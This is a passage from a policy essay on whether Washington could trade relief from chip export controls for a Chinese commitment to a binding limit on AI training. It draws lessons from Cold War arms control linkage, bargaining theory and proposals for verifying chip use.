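The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top body, discussed the question the next day. In the record of the meeting, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Gorbachev at first says that Moscow needs the SS-20s to delay SDI. He also asks whether it could "sell" its intermediate-range missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were still fighting. Dobrynin, by then one of his advisers, replies that this will not work because the Americans want neither.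 By the end of the meeting, Gorbachev supports untying the package.

Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February, and the United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March, according to a negotiating history released by the CIA. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, less than ten months after the Politburo meeting. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After Moscow dropped the link that had blocked every kind of agreement at Reykjavik, the two sides quickly reached the easiest one.

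Gorbachev had to make other concessions. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 239 new SS-23s, which Moscow said could fly only 400 kilometres and so should have been exempt. Gorbachev also stopped asking for limits on British and French missiles, and offered more intrusive inspections than Washington was ready for.

In return, Gorbachev got the United States to remove missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But he got no limit on SDI, and he had to wait until 1991 to sign the treaty on strategic weapons that he had hoped to sign in 1988. He probably lost little by giving up the link to SDI, since Reagan had shown at Reykjavik that he would not trade it away.

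Moscow also wanted West Germany's Pershing IA missiles gone, but Washington refused on principle to negotiate about an ally's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl solved the problem in August 1987 by announcing that West Germany would eliminate the missiles once the American and Soviet ones were gone. Allies could help with an AI deal in the same way. If Beijing wanted relief from Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment, those governments could announce it themselves.

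The dispute over missile defence continued. Russia's parliament later made START II, a 1993 treaty on strategic weapons, conditional on the ABM Treaty staying in force. When George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which never took effect. Moscow raised missile defence again in 2009 but got only a mention of it in the preamble to a later treaty, New START. If Beijing signed an AI limit without getting relief from chip restrictions, it would probably keep raising those restrictions in the same way.

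### Which links helped?

| What was linked | Who imposed the link | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms talks and Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Johnson | Delayed the talks |
| Strategic arms talks and Vietnam, the Middle East and Berlin, 1969 | Nixon and Kissinger | Short further delay; some movement on Berlin only |
| Soviet missiles and American missile defence, 1969–72 | Nixon, to get limits on Soviet missiles | Helped to produce SALT I |
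| Trade benefits and emigration, 1974 | Congress | Destroyed the trade agreement; arms talks continued |
| SALT II and Afghanistan, 1979–80 | Carter, facing opposition in the Senate | Prevented ratification |
| Missile cuts and SDI, 1986 | Gorbachev | Blocked an agreement until he dropped it |
| START II and the ABM Treaty, to 2002 | Russia's parliament | The treaty never took effect |

The only link in the table that clearly helped arms control was the exchange of limits on missiles for limits on missile defence. Each government was willing to give up something the other wanted stopped. Gorbachev tried a similar exchange at Reykjavik, but Reagan valued SDI far more than Nixon had valued the earlier defences. Trading chip licences for a training cap would be closer to these two exchanges than to Jackson–Vanik. Whether it worked would depend on how reluctant Washington was to license the chips.

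### How Chinese writers read this history

McGuire attributes to Chinese military strategists the view that arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union, but he names no text for it. The best-known Chinese military work on the subject, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* from the Academy of Military Sciences, is more balanced. Gregory Kulacki translated part of it for the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015). The book says that arms control helps to prevent nuclear war and saves money, but also calls it an important means by which the big nuclear powers protect their own superiority and weaken their rivals.

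In the passages Kulacki translated, the Chinese officers conclude that a country's bargaining power depends on its weapons, and they don't blame arms control for the Soviet decline. They write that China was still comparatively weak, so it should build up its strength and prepare to take the initiative in later talks. If they think the same way about AI, they will advise Xi to catch up before negotiating.

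China has long been suspicious of superpower arms control. In 1974, two years after SALT I, Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that "strategic arms limitation" was "empty talk" and that the superpowers' agreements were a facade, according to CCP Watch (2019). The Carnegie Endowment (2018) found a similar view of the INF Treaty in Beijing, where people often said that Washington and Moscow had both long been secretly preparing to leave it.

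*China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) describes how many Chinese strategists see American calls for nuclear talks as a trap to lock in US superiority. Hiim and Trøan think Beijing would almost certainly reject a deal on nuclear weapons alone. To interest China, Washington might also have to discuss missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and space, a package even larger than Gorbachev's.

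Civilian scholars are often more favourable to arms control. Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, wrote in 2019 that the INF Treaty was a milestone and a pillar of global strategic stability. Wu compares the superpowers' agreements to the magic needle that calms the sea in Chinese mythology, because they steadied the whole relationship. But he warns that a country harms its security if it concedes too much to get an agreement signed. He notes that Washington wants to limit China's conventional missiles, and he expects it to give something in return, though he says it is unclear what that would be.

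The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty, which gives some basis to the idea that concessions weakened it. But concessions are a poor explanation for its collapse, because it still had thousands of strategic warheads when it fell apart in 1991. In a speech that leaked in 2013, Xi blamed the collapse on a loss of ideological conviction and of Party control over the army. A Chinese negotiator could still believe that arms concessions caused the collapse, or fear that rivals at home believed it, and would then find it very hard to accept a one-sided deal like Gorbachev's.

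### Where the comparison with AI fails

The two superpowers were roughly equal by the time they limited their weapons. The Office of the Historian notes that Nixon learned on taking office that the Soviet Union had reached rough strategic parity after years of American superiority. Moscow could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority, and Washington could use one to stop the Soviet build-up. China has no such parity in AI computing power. The 1963 test ban is the exception, because the United States was then far ahead in warheads, but the ban barely limited either side's arsenal. American and Soviet experience therefore offers little guidance on how to get the weaker side to accept a limit that significantly constrains it.

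The superpowers also traded little with each other, never more than a few billion dollars' worth of goods a year. Moscow could reject the 1972 trade agreement without losing much, and it had no way to shut down American factories in response. The United States and China trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth a year, and each has shown that it can hurt the other's industries. They have far more to offer each other than the superpowers did, but any tariff dispute could threaten an AI agreement tied to trade.

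The largest difference is that the Soviet Union did not need American parts to build its nuclear weapons. Some American technology may have helped slightly. In 1972 Washington allowed the sale of machines for grinding miniature ball bearings, which critics later claimed had made Soviet missiles more accurate. But no American president could have offered Moscow warheads in exchange for a limit on warheads, and Moscow never asked for them. Chinese AI companies depend heavily on American computing power, so the obvious thing to offer Beijing for an AI limit is more computing power, which is what the limit would restrict. China could use chips sold under an AI treaty to train the models the treaty forbids, whereas the Soviet Union could at worst have used Kissinger's grain to feed its soldiers.

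## Would paying Beijing's price make a limit on AI possible or defeat it?

In return for a binding limit on AI, Chinese negotiators would probably want better access to chips, or to the memory and machines needed to make them. Washington could offer this access to get China to sign an agreement it would otherwise reject. But the access would also give China more of the computing power that the agreement restricts, which could defeat the purpose of the limit.

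### How adding an issue can make or break a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that in most well-known cases of linkage, governments were trying to use their power over one issue to win on others. They described another reason for linking issues, based on the economic theory of exchange. If two governments care most about different issues, each can concede on the issue it cares less about, and both end up better off.

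Adding an issue can also do harm, according to *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983). It can create or enlarge the "zone of possible agreement", the terms that both sides prefer to no deal, but it can instead shrink or destroy that zone, or help the stronger side take more. The paper also warns that bigger packages bring unintended complexity and that the linked issues may affect each other in unforeseen ways.

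Here is how this might work for AI, using invented numbers. Suppose a limit on AI is worth 4 to the United States and −2 to China. Relief from chip controls is worth −2 to the United States and 5 to China. A concession on Taiwan is worth −8 to the United States and 6 to China. Each government signs if its total is above zero.

| Package | Value to the US | Value to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
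| AI limit alone | +4 | −2 | China refuses |
| Chip relief alone | −2 | +5 | The US refuses |
| AI limit and chip relief | +2 | +3 | Both sign |
| AI limit, chip relief and Taiwan | −6 | +9 | The US refuses |

Chip relief makes the deal possible because China values it more than the United States minds giving it. The United States would lose more from a concession on Taiwan than China would gain, so including one defeats the deal. China could in theory make up the difference with a further concession of its own, but the two countries would gain more in total by leaving Taiwan out.

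The limit is probably worth less to Washington after chip relief than before, which the example has so far ignored. With more chips, China could more easily train a forbidden model in secret and could run more copies of permitted models. Call the resulting loss to the United States e. The package is then worth 2 − e to Washington, which should sign only if e is below 2. China still gains 3, and perhaps more, because the limit now constrains it less. Beijing might therefore most want a package that Washington should refuse.

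The result depends heavily on how much relief Washington grants. China needs a gain of only slightly more than 2 to make signing worthwhile. Just over 40 per cent of the relief would provide that, and Washington would lose about 0.8. If the damage to the limit shrinks in proportion to the relief, Washington would gain overall as long as full relief would have caused damage of less than about 8. Beijing would hold out for more than its minimum.

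### Does linkage work in practice?

The most systematic evidence comes from military alliances. Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) tests whether offers of trade cooperation made agreement more likely in European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Earlier data mostly covered signed treaties, so it couldn't show how often an offer failed. Poast searched diplomatic histories for negotiations that ended without a treaty and added them to an existing database of alliances. He then matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, and compared how often each kind ended in a treaty.

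Offers to expand the talks in this way raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points, according to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. That figure may be too high, because historians may have failed to record some offers in talks that collapsed. After allowing for this, Poast put the effect at no more than 23 points, which would still be substantial.

The data are thin, though, because only 20 of Poast's 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 included an offer of trade or aid. Diplomats may also have offered trade mainly when they already sensed that a deal was close, and matching cannot fully correct for that. And allies usually want each other to be strong, whereas the United States and China would be limiting a rival. The study is decent evidence that linkage can help, but it provides little evidence of how much chip relief would.

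Poast got the opposite result for the years before 1860, when a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. He urged great caution because the sample was small. His explanation is that European governments did not yet see much value in free trade, and that some suspected Britain of promoting it for its own benefit. Beijing's treatment of the H200 looks somewhat similar. Officials who suspect Washington of trying to keep China dependent on American chips won't give up much for those chips.

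Linkage may also help agreements last. In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) studied buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought each other. They are a hard test of treaty credibility because their allies have good reason to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often than those without them, and their allies were less likely to break the terms opportunistically. One likely reason is that trade continues, so a government that breaks the treaty has something to lose. In an AI deal, this would favour concessions that China keeps receiving over those it receives in full at signing.

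### Should Washington trade chip controls for safety?

American experts began arguing about this in May 2026, when the press reported that the two governments were considering AI talks. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening its controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. He called the controls "an act of aggression", according to the news site Domino Theory, and argued that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI.

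If the controls make little difference, Washington would lose little by lifting them, but Beijing would also gain little and have little reason to accept a limit in return. Mallaby's trade would work only if China valued an easing of the controls more than the United States feared it. That may be possible, because Chinese companies want chips to serve ordinary customers as well as to train leading models.

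#### The case for pressure

McGuire considers a trade like Mallaby's a gamble on China's goodwill. The only alternatives he sees are waiting for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing or tightening export controls until China wants a deal. He favours tightening the controls, alongside a safety dialogue in which American officials refuse to discuss them.

McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, because China makes so little AI computing power of its own. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to see even modest constraints on it as a gain. He expects Beijing would also comply with the agreement, because superior American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

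In terms of the example, McGuire wants to raise the value of the limit to China from −2 to above zero, so that China would accept it without concessions from Washington. But the same pressure could lower the limit's value to the United States, because a country two years ahead has less reason to restrain itself. McGuire would presumably answer that Washington would still want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, a risk he thinks both countries share. That supports rules on misuse more strongly than it supports a cap on American training.

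Pressure would also work slowly. A lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month, and only if China stops improving. Stretching the lead from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and to 24 at least 16. If Chinese developers kept advancing at half the American pace, those increases would take 20 and 32 months, which from December 2026 means August 2028 and August 2029. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress, or IFP. If they are right, Beijing might become willing to negotiate only after the time when a limit would have been most useful.

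Anthropic also wants tighter controls. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), released on the day Xi and Trump met in Beijing, describes two futures. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and can use its lead to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. In the other, the two countries are roughly level, companies release models without proper testing, and governments avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. The paper cites an analysis which found that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. On those figures, American leverage would grow for a while even without new controls.

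Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends. The paper supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but it doesn't propose a binding limit, and its main aim is to keep the United States ahead. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of ignoring evidence that contradicts its beliefs. In China, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) calls the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complains that it advocates tougher measures instead of dialogue.

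#### The case against pressure

Domino Theory reported that Paul Triolo thinks Anthropic has not explained how closer cooperation on safety could survive what he calls "sharper competitive denial". He also thinks Americans who publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

Triolo also argues, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, that American export controls have backfired by speeding up the growth of China's chip industry and pushing Beijing to build its own system of controls on critical minerals. He expects that system to constrain American policy for at least a decade. If he is right, Washington cannot assume that more pressure will increase its leverage. China can retaliate with controls of its own, as it did before the Busan truce.

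The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. Pressure has not ended the talks, but it hasn't visibly increased Beijing's interest in a limit either. Guo Shan told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly smuggled into China. Bessent said in May that the two governments would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is. He may well be right, but he was talking about a dialogue, which requires Beijing to give up almost nothing.

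#### Are chips worth bargaining over?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that both American parties overrate chips. Smugglers get around export controls, developers find ways to do more with less computing power, and much of the benefit of AI comes from using it widely, which often doesn't require the best models. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly competitive models despite the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that Washington's export controls cannot stop powerful AI from spreading.

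DeepSeek is now a weaker example. Anthropic cites US government and press reports that the company trained its latest model on American chips it could not legally buy. According to IFP, the White House has also claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand. If these reports are right, Chinese companies have kept up partly by using American chips, so those chips must be valuable to them.

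The objection about efficiency is more serious, but it applies more to the limit itself than to the payment. IFP says developers may be making training at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could use 10²⁶ operations next year to train a model that would need 10²⁷ today, whether or not Washington had sold China any chips.

#### How much would relief weaken the limit?

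Nobody has measured e, but IFP's estimates give a rough idea of how much chips matter. IFP thinks the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and could have more than 100 times as much with tighter controls, which would add "several months" to its lead. To extend the lead beyond two years, IFP's best case, Washington would also have to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models (distillation). One industry estimate puts the gain from that at about seven months.

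Suppose a tenfold change in relative computing power shifts the lead by about six months, and each doubling has the same effect. Doubling China's computing power would then shorten the American lead by a little under two months. This is a crude extrapolation, since the real relationship may be much less regular, but it suggests that moderate chip relief would narrow the lead by less than its opponents fear.

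The harm would extend beyond the lead, because China could also run twice as many AI systems, including military ones. Bresnick reports that the Chinese military wants AI for guiding drone swarms, fusing battlefield data and helping commanders make decisions, and that DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in its procurement documents. Only some of these uses need advanced chips, but a training cap would not prevent those.

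### Could Washington pay in a less damaging way?

The damage depends heavily on whether inspectors can keep track of the chips. If the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five days. A secret project with 5 per cent of them would need about three months. With 1.5 per cent, the share of existing chips that Plan A expects the governments to miss, it would need more than ten months.

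#### Chips under inspection

Washington could sell chips only to data centres that let inspectors check how they use them. IFP describes several possible methods. Modern AI chips can already report some facts about the code they are running in a way that is hard to fake. Power meters could help distinguish training from answering users' questions, because training usually draws more electricity, in large synchronised peaks. Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the computations and compare the results with the operator's records, as tax officials audit a few returns to deter cheating.

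Most of this technology has no working prototype yet, and developers might be able to disguise training as ordinary use. IFP wants the US government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and have intelligence agencies look for ways to cheat it. It acknowledges that other governments may trust verification technology less if Washington helped to develop it. Chinese officials would surely worry that American monitoring devices could spy on their companies or shut down their chips. IFP suggests that the two governments use the AI dialogue to discuss which methods they would accept, and whether they or a third party would do the auditing. These talks would require little of either government and wouldn't commit them to a limit.

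Alternatively, Chinese companies could rent more computing power inside the United States, which the November rule still allows. American officials could see where the chips were and cut off a customer overnight. Beijing would value this access less than chips in China for the same reasons, and it might not let companies send sensitive data abroad.

#### Relief in instalments

Washington could relax controls in steps as inspectors confirmed that China was complying, instead of lifting them at signing. If the relief in the example were divided into four equal parts and China cheated after the first, China would have received relief worth 1.25 instead of 5, and the United States would have given up 0.5 instead of 2.

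This only works if Washington can withdraw the relief it grants, and some kinds are much easier to withdraw than others. It cannot take back chips or a lithography machine after delivery. But Chinese factories use up memory as they make processors, so a halt in deliveries would hurt them as soon as their stocks ran out. Chipmaking machines also need regular servicing. Anthropic wants Washington to restrict that servicing further, which suggests that permission to service the machines China already has would be valuable to Beijing. Washington could grant that permission without supplying any new equipment, and could later withdraw it.

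Triolo has proposed, for commercial reasons, a sliding scale for what American companies may sell to China. The limit would rise as chips improved, so that China could always buy chips some distance behind the best. Negotiators could adapt this plan by making each increase part of what Beijing receives for accepting limits on AI. Washington could then freeze the scale if inspectors found a violation.

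The threat to stop chip deliveries would weaken over time, though. Bresnick argues that Beijing knows Washington could cut off its chips at any moment, and so will keep subsidising its own chip industry however many American chips it can buy. Once Chinese factories can make most of the chips the country needs, China will lose little if American deliveries stop.

Instalments would also be risky for China, which might hold back its developers for two years and then see a new American president cancel the remaining relief. It could resume training but would not recover the lost time. Chinese negotiators would therefore want large early instalments, while American negotiators would want to keep the best ones for the end.

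#### Tariffs and blacklists

Washington could avoid most of the damage by offering something other than computing power. Suppose tariff cuts are a loss of 2 for the United States and a gain of 3 for China. Combined with the AI limit, they would give the United States a net gain of 2 and China a net gain of 1, so both would sign. Beijing would prefer chip relief, which would give it a net gain of 3, but Washington would prefer tariff cuts if chip relief weakened the limit at all.

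Trump set a precedent when he halved a tariff in return for Chinese controls on fentanyl chemicals. But even small tariff deals have been hard to finish. Trump told Xi in November that each country had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and the deal was still not final a week before they met, according to CNA. Guo asked how the two sides could discuss a broader deal if they "cannot deliver even on this small amount of products".

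Tariff cuts on goods such as toys and furniture also do nothing about the imbalance in chips, so they are a poor answer if Beijing objects to a limit mainly because it would preserve the American advantage in computing power. Removing companies from the Entity List has a similar weakness, because the companies Washington could safely remove are not the ones Beijing cares most about.

The table compares the main ways to pay. The entries are rough judgments.

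| Payment | Damage to the limit | Can Washington stop it? | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chipmaking machines | High, for years | Hardly, once it has delivered them | High |
| Memory, or servicing of existing machines | Moderate | Yes, with effect within months | High |
| Chips in inspected data centres | Moderate, or low if inspection works well | Future deliveries only | Moderate |
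| Computing power rented in the US | Low | Yes, at once | Low to moderate |
| Tariff cuts | Very low | Yes, quickly | Moderate |
| Removal of non-technology firms from blacklists | Very low | Yes, quickly | Low |

Among technology concessions, memory and servicing look like the best compromise, because Beijing wants them and Washington could cut them off before they had done all their damage. Offering less chip relief and making up the difference with tariff cuts might work better still.

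### Who could keep the promise?

Beijing would have to believe that the payment would last. If it thought there was a probability p that chip relief would survive, the relief would be worth about 5p to it in the example. It would sign only if 5p were greater than 2, which means a probability above 40 per cent. (This assumes that China could not easily leave the limit if Washington cancelled the relief.)

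American chip policy, which Chatham House calls "inconsistent and mercurial", has given Beijing little reason for confidence. Biden issued a rule that restricted chip sales worldwide, and Trump scrapped it in May 2025. Trump then allowed H200 sales while Congress worked on tighter controls. More recently, the Treasury and the Commerce Department disagreed over the November rule.

Washington has also weakened its position by offering chips without asking for any limit on AI in return. Trump approved the H200 this way and has suggested that Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years. If Beijing expects to receive chips worth 3 to it without signing anything, it has no reason to accept a package that is also worth 3. The November rule on remote access strengthened Washington's position by giving it a restriction it could later offer to relax.

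#### What Congress could block

The president can relax many of the chip controls without Congress, because they are Commerce Department regulations. The next president can restore them just as easily. Several bills would limit the president's power to relax the controls. IFP says the AI OVERWATCH Act would write the ban on selling China the most advanced American chips into law. It also says that congressional leaders planned to attach the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. If both became law, a president who wanted to offer Beijing advanced chips or equipment would need Congress to agree.

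A third bill could make a deal easier. The Chip Security Act would require AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Its supporters want to stop smuggling, but inspectors could also use it to check that chips sold under an AI agreement had stayed where they were supposed to be.

The Democrats' victory in November will probably affect chip controls less than Trump's authority in general. Congress was already moving towards tighter controls under the Republicans, and members of both parties support them. But Trump will now face a hostile majority in both chambers for the last two years of his term. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets in January, and that time to preserve the détente is running out.

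An agreement that needed Congress's approval would be harder to get, but Beijing could trust it more. Congress could pass a law that relaxed specified controls for as long as an international body certified that China was observing the limit. A new president could not then cancel the relief at will, and it would end automatically if China cheated. Congress would have to leave out its other grievances against China, since Jackson–Vanik shows what can happen when it adds them. Neither party has yet given any sign that it would support such a law.

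Without one, Beijing would have good reason to demand concessions that Washington could not take back, such as chipmaking machines or a very large early delivery of chips. These would weaken the limit most. Washington, which doubts China's promises just as much, would offer staged concessions and tariff cuts that it could cancel, and Beijing would value them much less. The two governments could therefore fail to agree on terms even if both wanted the limit.
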